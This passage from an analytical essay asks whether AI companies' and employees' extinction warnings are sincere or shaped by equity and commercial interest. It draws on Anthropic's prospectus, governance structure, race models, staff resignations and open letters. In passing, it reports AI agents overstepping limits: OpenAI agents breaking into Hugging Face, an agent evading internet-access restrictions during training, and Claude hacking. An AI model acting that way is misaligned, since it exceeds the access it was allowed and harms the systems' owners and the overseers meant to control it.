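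Journalists emphasized the length of the risk section in Anthropic's draft prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* compares its roughly 80 pages of risks, out of 261, with about 38 out of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. But the listings expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Most of Anthropic's risk pages concern ordinary matters such as chip supplies, lawsuits and large customers. According to Mint's column, the prospectus mentions existential risks to humanity three times and national security 22 times.

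Anthropic has a legal reason to include the warning, whatever its leaders believe. American regulators check whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, without judging whether its shares are a good investment. The law professor John Coffee told the Hindustan Times that once regulators have cleared the disclosures, the company is less exposed to securities fraud claims if disaster strikes. If the prospectus had omitted the danger and the shares had later collapsed after an accident, investors' lawyers would have quoted Amodei's public risk estimates in court.

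The warning is therefore poor evidence that executives privately believe in the risk, or that they are using it as a sales pitch. A careful lawyer might recommend the same sentence to executives who thought the chance was one in a thousand.

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that lawyers would describe extinction as regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and liability. The prospectus names the danger directly, but it also presents a good deal of the risk as harm to the company. For example, it warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm Anthropic's brand, business and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

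Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it plays down its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, this counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI companies warn of doom as marketing, because a company that used doom to sell shares would presumably emphasise it most to the people buying them. Anthropic seems to have been more alarming in Amodei's public essay than in the document it wrote for investors.

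Anthropic may be adjusting its tone to its audience, like the stock analysts whose recommendations were rosier than their forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because one man wrote the essay and lawyers helped write the prospectus. The documents also do not contradict each other about the danger, though they differ in emphasis.

The essay and the prospectus are harder to reconcile on what Anthropic should do. In the essay, AI's growing ability to build better AI is the main reason to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, that ability is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*.

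Anthropic is optimistic in its prospectus about the value of safety to its business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes the company's belief that building secure and trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". That belief would be convenient for an owner, since it implies little conflict between making AI safe and making money. Yet Anthropic also said in the draft that the returns on safety research were unclear and that it competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic had said in September that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

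### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law allows directors to put safety before profit but doesn't specify how often they should.

Two special classes of share decide who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they can choose the remaining three directors and ordinary shareholders together can't outvote them.

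This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster growth. It also means outside shareholders aren't to blame if the company takes reckless risks, since they can't force it to. The trust is a check on the founders, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than one built for AI safety.

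Anthropic's founders still have enormous holdings, so its structure separates control from money only for the trustees. The structure lets a few people act on their beliefs, which makes those beliefs matter more than they would at a company run for its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might make some investors pay less for the shares.

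### What the share price can show

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value changed a good deal before trading began. The table's October and early November figures are what prospective buyers considered fair, according to The Paypers. The last two figures count all the shares Anthropic has promised as well as those already issued.

| Time in 2026 | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Amodei's essay and the leaked draft were already public | Up to $2 trillion |
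| Later in October | Anthropic briefed investors on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4% in a day | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| 18 November | Anthropic set the price at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Trading closed at $97.17 | About $1.8 trillion |

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. It sold 956 million shares at the higher price, far more shares than it first intended, and the first trade was at $111.50, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the total raised at $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

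Months of warnings did not scare investors away. But the price doesn't show whether the warnings attracted them, because nobody knows what they would have paid if Anthropic had said nothing. The $2 trillion estimate came after the essay and the leaked draft, and the later fall followed news about finances and the wider market. The full prospectus became public around the time investors were reconsidering, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of that news.

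The first weeks of trading are an unreliable guide. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the largest listings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year. It also quotes an analyst who declined to treat the sale as a "verdict on AI".

Daily trading allows a better test. If warnings help to sell Anthropic's shares, the share price should rise relative to other AI companies' in the hours after its leaders say something alarming and unexpected. Researchers would have to exclude warnings that came with news of a new model or an accident. The test would show whether Anthropic benefits from alarm, as critics usually assume, but not whether Amodei warns people in order to gain that benefit.

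### Promises and pauses

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Commercial interest can easily explain the removal. In February the company had a powerful new model, Mythos, and strong rivals, so a pause would have hurt its business much more than when Anthropic made the promise. The removal is also easy to explain if Amodei's beliefs about the danger have not changed, since he may think that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. Lukács would expect ownership to have the most influence on views about remedies, such as this one, but Amodei could still hold it sincerely even though it is convenient for him.

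OpenAI, whose leaders have usually sounded less alarmed than Anthropic's, stopped some of its work several times that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer.

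These pauses slowed the companies in a close race, which is evidence against the idea that they will never give up speed. But a company that didn't believe in extinction risk and cared only about its profits over the next two years might also have paused, because few customers would buy an agent that might break into other people's systems, and each new accident made strict laws more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic also behaved more alike under pressure than their reputations would suggest, as we would expect if their situation matters more than their leaders' fears.

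The most detailed argument about Anthropic's conduct is between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets out both sides. Calvin's complaints include the abandoned pause, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn, that blamed hacking by Claude on misconfigured tests. Amodei admitted some mistakes and listed safety measures that had cost the company money.

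Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up a significant part of the company's lead, which was several months. Anthropic also blocks biological questions to prevent anyone from making weapons, and it blocks so many that competitors advertise their more permissive models to its customers. It refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

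Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each measure. Delaying Mythos, for instance, also reduced the chance of a lawsuit. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were expensive but thinks circumstances compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

The action hardest to explain by profit is Anthropic's refusal to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic largely won in court in August, then lost a separate ruling in September. The risk to the company was large and immediate, though its leaders may have expected to gain in reputation. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept harm to its business for its principles. But because the dispute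 was about how governments use AI, it doesn't show how likely Anthropic's leaders think extinction is.

### Lobbying and business models

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back. A law requiring developers to monitor misuse would therefore be fairly cheap for Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, but an open developer couldn't fully obey it. Makers of open models are also taking business from both companies by charging less, so LeCun's suspicion makes commercial sense, although he worked for Meta, then a leading maker of open models, when he voiced it.

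But some of Anthropic's lobbying doesn't fit the idea that it wants regulation to shut out newcomers. It supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law burdens Anthropic and spares most of its small rivals. Amodei says Anthropic argued for an even stronger version.

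Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These restrictions hold back Chinese competitors, many of which release open models, but they annoy Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips and has invested in it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the restrictions. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October is easier to explain by self-interest, because it would have replaced significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

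AI companies with similar products differ in their election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

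Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not strictly OpenAI's conduct. But if business models determined politics, we would expect the leaders of the two largest sellers of closed models to be on the same side. Anthropic may be protecting a reputation for safety that OpenAI doesn't have, in which case both companies are still following their interests. Anyone who argues this has to explain why Anthropic chose to depend on that reputation, and its founders' beliefs are an obvious part of the answer.

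### Racing towards an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a situation in which it is rational for a firm to build something that it expects to do more harm than good, even to itself. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays success. A disaster harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

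A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. The first firm to succeed wins 100 if all goes well, and a disaster costs every firm 300. Let n be the number of identical firms and p the probability of disaster when one of them succeeds. Compared with a world in which nobody builds AGI, a firm's own success is worth

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 300

With five firms and a 28 per cent chance of disaster, that is 72 − 84 = −12. The firm would prefer that nobody succeeded. But if a rival succeeds, the firm faces the same possible disaster without the prize, which is worth −84. When it competes, it has a one-in-five chance of the prize, so it can expect

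(1 − p) × 100 / 5 − p × 300 ≈ −70

If one firm withdraws, the other four continue. Suppose they then feel less pressure to hurry, and the chance of disaster drops to 26 per cent. The firm that withdrew can expect −78, so it does better by staying. The table repeats the calculation for fewer firms, with results rounded to whole numbers and an assumed 15 per cent chance of disaster if only one firm is left.

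| Firms | Chance of disaster | Value of one's own success | Expected result of staying | Expected result of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 | −45 |
| 3 | 23% | 8 | −43 | −60 |
| 4 | 26% | −4 | −60 | −69 |
| 5 | 28% | −12 | −70 | −78 |

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, success is still worth having when two or three firms compete, but worse than nothing when there are four or five. Every firm keeps racing anyway. They call the number of firms at which this changes the critical market size. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of disaster below that size and raise it above.

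The five firms in the example aren't deceiving themselves. They all know that the chance of disaster is 28 per cent, and they would behave the same way if they thought it was 5 per cent. A firm would gain by leaving only if its departure cut the chance from 28 per cent to below about 23 per cent. As in Marx's account of competition, a company's haste doesn't show that its leaders disbelieve their own warnings.

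A company in such a race may ask for rules that bind everyone, as the Staffordshire potters did. Bueno de Mesquita says that such calls need not be acts of "public-minded restraint" alone (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought slowing down was so important. In the simplified example, a firm that followed this advice by withdrawing would lose, even though it would gain if every firm stopped.

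The published model is more favorable to unilateral promises. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Anthropic's promise to pause might have been such a commitment, but a company can hardly convince its rivals with a policy it is free to rewrite. Anthropic has since removed the promise, which showed that it had never been binding.

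Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a responsible company at the front of the race raises standards for everyone, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The model partly supports this, because it shows that a cautious, publicly funded project could encourage private firms to be more careful. But that project would help by putting safety ahead of speed, while Anthropic says it has to stay at the frontier to have any influence. If Anthropic moves as fast as its rivals, it is just another competitor in the model, and more competitors mean more danger.

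Whether fear of a catastrophe would change how AI companies act depends on a model's assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Convincing AI leaders of the danger would do little to slow them down if the first model is closer to the truth, but it could stop the race if Fudenberg and Koh are right. In that case, anything that kept leaders' risk estimates low, including owning shares in their companies, would matter a great deal.

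The 2025 paper also finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment. But liability deters a company only if it expects to pay for the harm, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Damages far beyond what a company owns deter it no more than the prospect of bankruptcy does, and no one could sue after human extinction.

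## Employees who keep or give up their equity

Like a company that quits the race to build AGI, an employee who resigns leaves others to carry on the work, and she may lose a fortune in shares. If she resigns anyway and says AI frightens her, the loss is a reason to believe her. Employees who stay and keep their shares are harder to interpret, because many of them say they are frightened too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

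Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He held vested equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened to cancel the equity unless he promised not to disparage the company, and he refused to sign.

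*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reporter Kelsey Piper, who found that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to admit that the agreement existed. They had sixty days to sign. When one of them turned down the first version and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity and instead told him he could lose the chance to sell it, according to documents Vox reviewed. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so the sales it organised were almost the only way for staff to turn them into cash.

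Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could keep his, but he had made his decision expecting to lose it.

He could have resigned, signed the papers and kept the money. He refused so that he could criticise OpenAI freely, which shows how much he valued that freedom but is only indirect evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was. His case does count against the claim that a large stake stops people from reaching conclusions that threaten its value, since he reached such a conclusion while nearly everything he owned depended on OpenAI. It doesn't show how many colleagues would have agreed with him if they had owned less.

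The agreements also make vesting a weaker test of whether dependence on an employer keeps people quiet, because OpenAI could still threaten vested shares. William Saunders, who had worked there on controlling future AI systems, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. In June, after OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises, he signed a public letter demanding a right to warn about the risks of AI. His freedom to speak had probably changed more than his beliefs. Four of the letter's thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names.

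### Two months short of vesting

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He left without any shares because he had been there for four months and employees' shares begin to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so a wish to protect that equity can't easily explain what he said.

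The size of his sacrifice depends on what he would otherwise have done. Suppose Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares over four years. If he would have stayed for all four, he gave up $4 million. If he had already decided to leave and was only choosing the date, waiting two more months would have earned him an eighth of that, or $500,000. His choice not to wait suggests that he either found the work hard to bear or thought the warning was urgent. He told reporters the decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

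The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, was sceptical of his portrayal as having bravely sacrificed a lucrative career. He did gain something from the forfeit, since his post had more than 115 million views within days and he could tell interviewers that he had no shares to promote. An employee who cared mainly about being heard might have thought that a fair exchange. That possibility makes the loss a less exact measure of his fear, though it wouldn't make him insincere.

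Coxon's forfeiture of equity is also no evidence that he was right. Fortune (2026) complained that his warning was vague, offered no proof, and did not name any project that someone could shut down. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. That is a forecast, and giving up a lot of money to make it does not make it more accurate. Bankers who bought houses before the crash also staked their own money on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

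People also resign for several reasons. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the "world is in peril", but he also wanted to write and study poetry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). When someone is already ready for a different life, the value of any shares they give up overstates how much they sacrificed to give a warning.

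Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. That money may have made it easier for them to leave. A researcher with $10 million can afford to resign on principle, while a colleague with a mortgage and no vested shares may not be able to. Large holdings could therefore lead to more public warnings, even if they also made some holders less worried about AI risk.

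### What a $2 million forfeit reveals

Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $400,000 a year and will receive $2 million in shares if she stays for another two years. She resigns, saying that the work could kill everyone, and takes a job at a bank for $900,000 a year. Over the two years she makes $1.8 million at the bank, compared with the $2.8 million she would have made by staying. Resigning therefore costs her $1 million, half the amount reporters would put in a headline about her lost shares.

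The cost of leaving would depend on her other offer. It would be $2.6 million if she went to a charity that paid $100,000 a year. A rival AI company that wanted her badly enough might replace all her shares, in which case leaving would cost her nothing and we couldn't infer anything from it about her views on AI risk.

She will take the job at the bank if leaving is worth more than $1 million to her. Let p be her risk estimate in percentage points, and let k be what she would pay, for each point, to avoid taking part in such work. Let b be the value of everything else she gains by leaving, such as rest, a reputation for courage, or the freedom to speak. She resigns if

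kp + b > $1 million

Suppose b is zero. If k is $500,000, she resigns once she thinks the risk is above 2 per cent, but if k is $25,000, she stays until she thinks it is above 40 per cent. Outsiders see the same resignation and the same loss in both cases. A colleague who puts the risk at 60 per cent, but whose k is $10,000, would give up only $600,000 to leave, so he stays, although he is more pessimistic than she is.

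If b is small, her forfeit shows that she has a real objection to the work. Someone who privately thought there was no risk would have no reason to give up $1 million, so we can rule out that her alarm is advertising for the company. But we can't infer p without knowing k, which depends on her conscience and on how rich she already is. To someone with $20 million, losing $1 million may matter less than losing a year's rent does to someone else. Kokotajlo's refusal is impressive mainly because he had little besides the equity.

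The term b is a problem because it is largest in the cases everyone hears about. An engineer who resigns with a viral post may gain an audience, a book contract or a job with a campaign. One who resigns silently gains none of these, so giving up her equity would be clearer evidence of conviction, but nobody outside the company will know about it.

### Frightened people who stay

The formula also leaves out people who think they reduce the danger by staying. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand what is at stake but believe no other company will act as responsibly. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped announce a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, encouraged those who remain to consider "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times. Anthropic's founders make this argument for the company as a whole. It could be correct even though an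 employee with $5 million in unvested shares has an extra reason to find it convincing.

Keeping a job at an AI company, and the shares that come with it, is poor evidence that someone thinks AI is safe. O'Callahan (2025) wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that he worked for Google DeepMind and believed AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity, and he stayed in his job. Evan Hubinger, who also stayed in his job leading alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought the risk from present models was low.

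Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that among developers' staff "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Senior employees usually have the most equity, so if he is right, those with the largest financial stake are the most worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares made people less concerned. They may have seen more alarming evidence than their juniors, or they may have joined early because they were already worried. Marks was giving his impression, though, and nobody has published figures to check it against.

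Other employees have offered to give up their shares voluntarily. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Nobody can offer him that trade, but if he means it, he thinks the danger is at least 1 per cent. His estimate could still be 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

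Some people keep their shares only because they have no way to sell them. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had left to start his own company but could not yet sell his vested equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He found it stressful to think about, but he suspected that most of his former colleagues were busy with their work and didn't dwell on theirs. If he is right, outsiders who know what an employee's shares are worth may overestimate how often the employee thinks about them.

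Resignations also change who is left to study. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. If worried employees leave and the others stay long enough to collect their shares, employees with more shares will appear less worried in a later survey, even if owning shares changed nobody's views.

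### Letters that cost little to sign

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The company was then preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

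Critics of OpenAI have taken this to mean that the staff chose money over safety. The money must have mattered to many of them, but it can't be the whole explanation. At most 70 people did not sign, so if 200 employees had joined too recently to have anything to sell, at least 130 of them signed anyway. They could have been protecting future shares, or they may have liked Altman, resented a dismissal that the board barely explained, or not wanted to be the only one on their team who refused. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. Microsoft had also promised to match employees' pay, so carrying out the threat might have cost them little. And the letter was about who should run the company, so we can't infer anyone's p(doom) from a signature.

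The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the danger itself. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), a user of a code-sharing site, and also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees provided 533, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The programmer Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

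The table shows a slightly later count from the first day. It comes from the researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

| Employer | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Proportion who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are rough. In an August article, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Fore (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, which would mean that up to a fifth of them had signed. Even with this uncertainty, Anthropic's staff were several times as likely to sign as Google's. Anthropic's employees own shares in a company that works only on AI, while Google's own shares in one that also sells advertising, so Anthropic's staff probably had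 more to lose from a slowdown. If equity mainly discouraged people from asking for a slowdown, Google's staff should have been more likely to sign. Selection is the obvious explanation, since Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI. It also helped that Anthropic's chief executive signed.

The signatories put neither their jobs nor their shares at risk by signing the letter, because they asked the government for help and did not ask any employer to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet nearly a quarter of the signatories remained anonymous. Some may have expected trouble from colleagues, strangers or a future employer, even though their current employer approved.

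Messages that employees never meant to publish are more useful than signatures for testing whether the alarm is marketing. After Coxon's post, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," adding that it was "just public-facing now". Another was glad that Coxon "took the group chat public", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Employees would not need to repeat a sales pitch to each other in private. However, the messages came from people who belonged to such chats and were willing to share them, so they show that some employees are sincere, but not how many.

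The AI safety non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said their fears were sincere and not marketing. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. People who agree to appear in a film of warnings are usually worried, so the videos don't show how common these fears are among employees.

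The BBC found people with similar careers who were not worried about extinction. Some answered its questions about the recent warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to the Albanian site Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company, said people gave mocking replies partly because they had heard the idea for years. He also said there were concrete dangers to prevent, such as users getting round a model's safeguards.

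Both the sceptics and those alarmed about AI risk include current and former employees of AI companies. Neither group is a random sample, and mocking the concern in a reply to a journalist involves as little personal sacrifice as signing a public statement.

### Cash or shares for the people who judge the risk

Employees who test whether a new model is safe usually receive shares, as their colleagues do. If they advise against releasing it, those shares may fall in value. One proposed remedy is to pay these employees the same total amount in cash.

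The largest AI companies could easily afford to pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Suppose a company pays each of its researchers $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares with cash would cost $30 million a year for 50 risk evaluators, compared with $600 million for 1,000 researchers.

One argument for letting evaluators keep their shares is that they are more convincing when they raise the alarm. A colleague who says a release should stop, though it will cost her as much as everyone else, is hard to dismiss as an outsider with nothing to lose. Testimony against interest is persuasive for the same reason. The argument is correct but incomplete, because an evaluator who raises fewer alarms may be more credible only because she keeps quiet in doubtful cases.

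Imagine that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An evaluator with shares reports a danger only when it is glaring, and one paid in cash reports anything that worries her:

| | Dangers reported | Dangers missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with shares | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Evaluator paid in cash | 18 | 2 | 8 | 69% |

The shareholder's alarms are more reliable, but she misses half of the dangerous models. A false alarm might delay a release by a month, while a missed danger could do far more harm. A company that cared about safety should therefore prefer the evaluator paid in cash and check her alarms carefully. Outsiders also have reason to prefer the evaluator paid in cash, because much of the public thinks that talk of extinction raises the share price. A shareholder's warning may therefore impress only her colleagues, who know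 that a delay lowers it.

One Anthropic employee says he doesn't notice his equity influencing him when he recommends something that would cost the company money, and that his friends, his colleagues and the city he lives in distort his judgement far more. His first point is weak, since the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's study also failed to notice most of their own bias. His second is more plausible. Paying an evaluator in cash instead of equity would remove one source of bias, but she would probably still lean towards her own company, as the study's flat-fee advisers leaned towards their clients, and she would still depend on the company for next year's salary.

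Giving the shares away might not remove even that one source. Anthropic has offered to match early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their holding. An employee with $2 million in shares could pledge $1 million and send $4 million to charity. If the share price halved before the donation, her remaining shares would lose $500,000 in value and her charities would receive $2 million less. She could therefore worry about the share price for unselfish reasons, as could the founders, who have pledged much more.

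Another proposal is a share that pays out only if AI improves the world safely. This would give evaluators a reason to prevent accidents that people survive. It would add little incentive to prevent extinction, since that would make ordinary shares worthless too.

Outside evaluators avoid the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a financial stake in pleasing its client. Mesazhi reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It also reports that more than 100 people in the field signed a letter asking for outside evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of developers.

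Anthropic has tried to deal with the problem when it hires. According to Fore, it asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had told the interviewer honestly that he would not be happy. Amodei is reportedly worried that such large sums could make it hard to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission.

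His answer doesn't show that he would have opposed the decision, since a person can be sorry to lose a fortune and still think the decision was right. Candidates can also answer the question well without giving anything up. Some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching, and a coach could supply a suitable reply in a minute. Anthropic would learn more by letting new employees trade their shares for cash worth somewhat less, although people who dislike financial risk would take that offer too.
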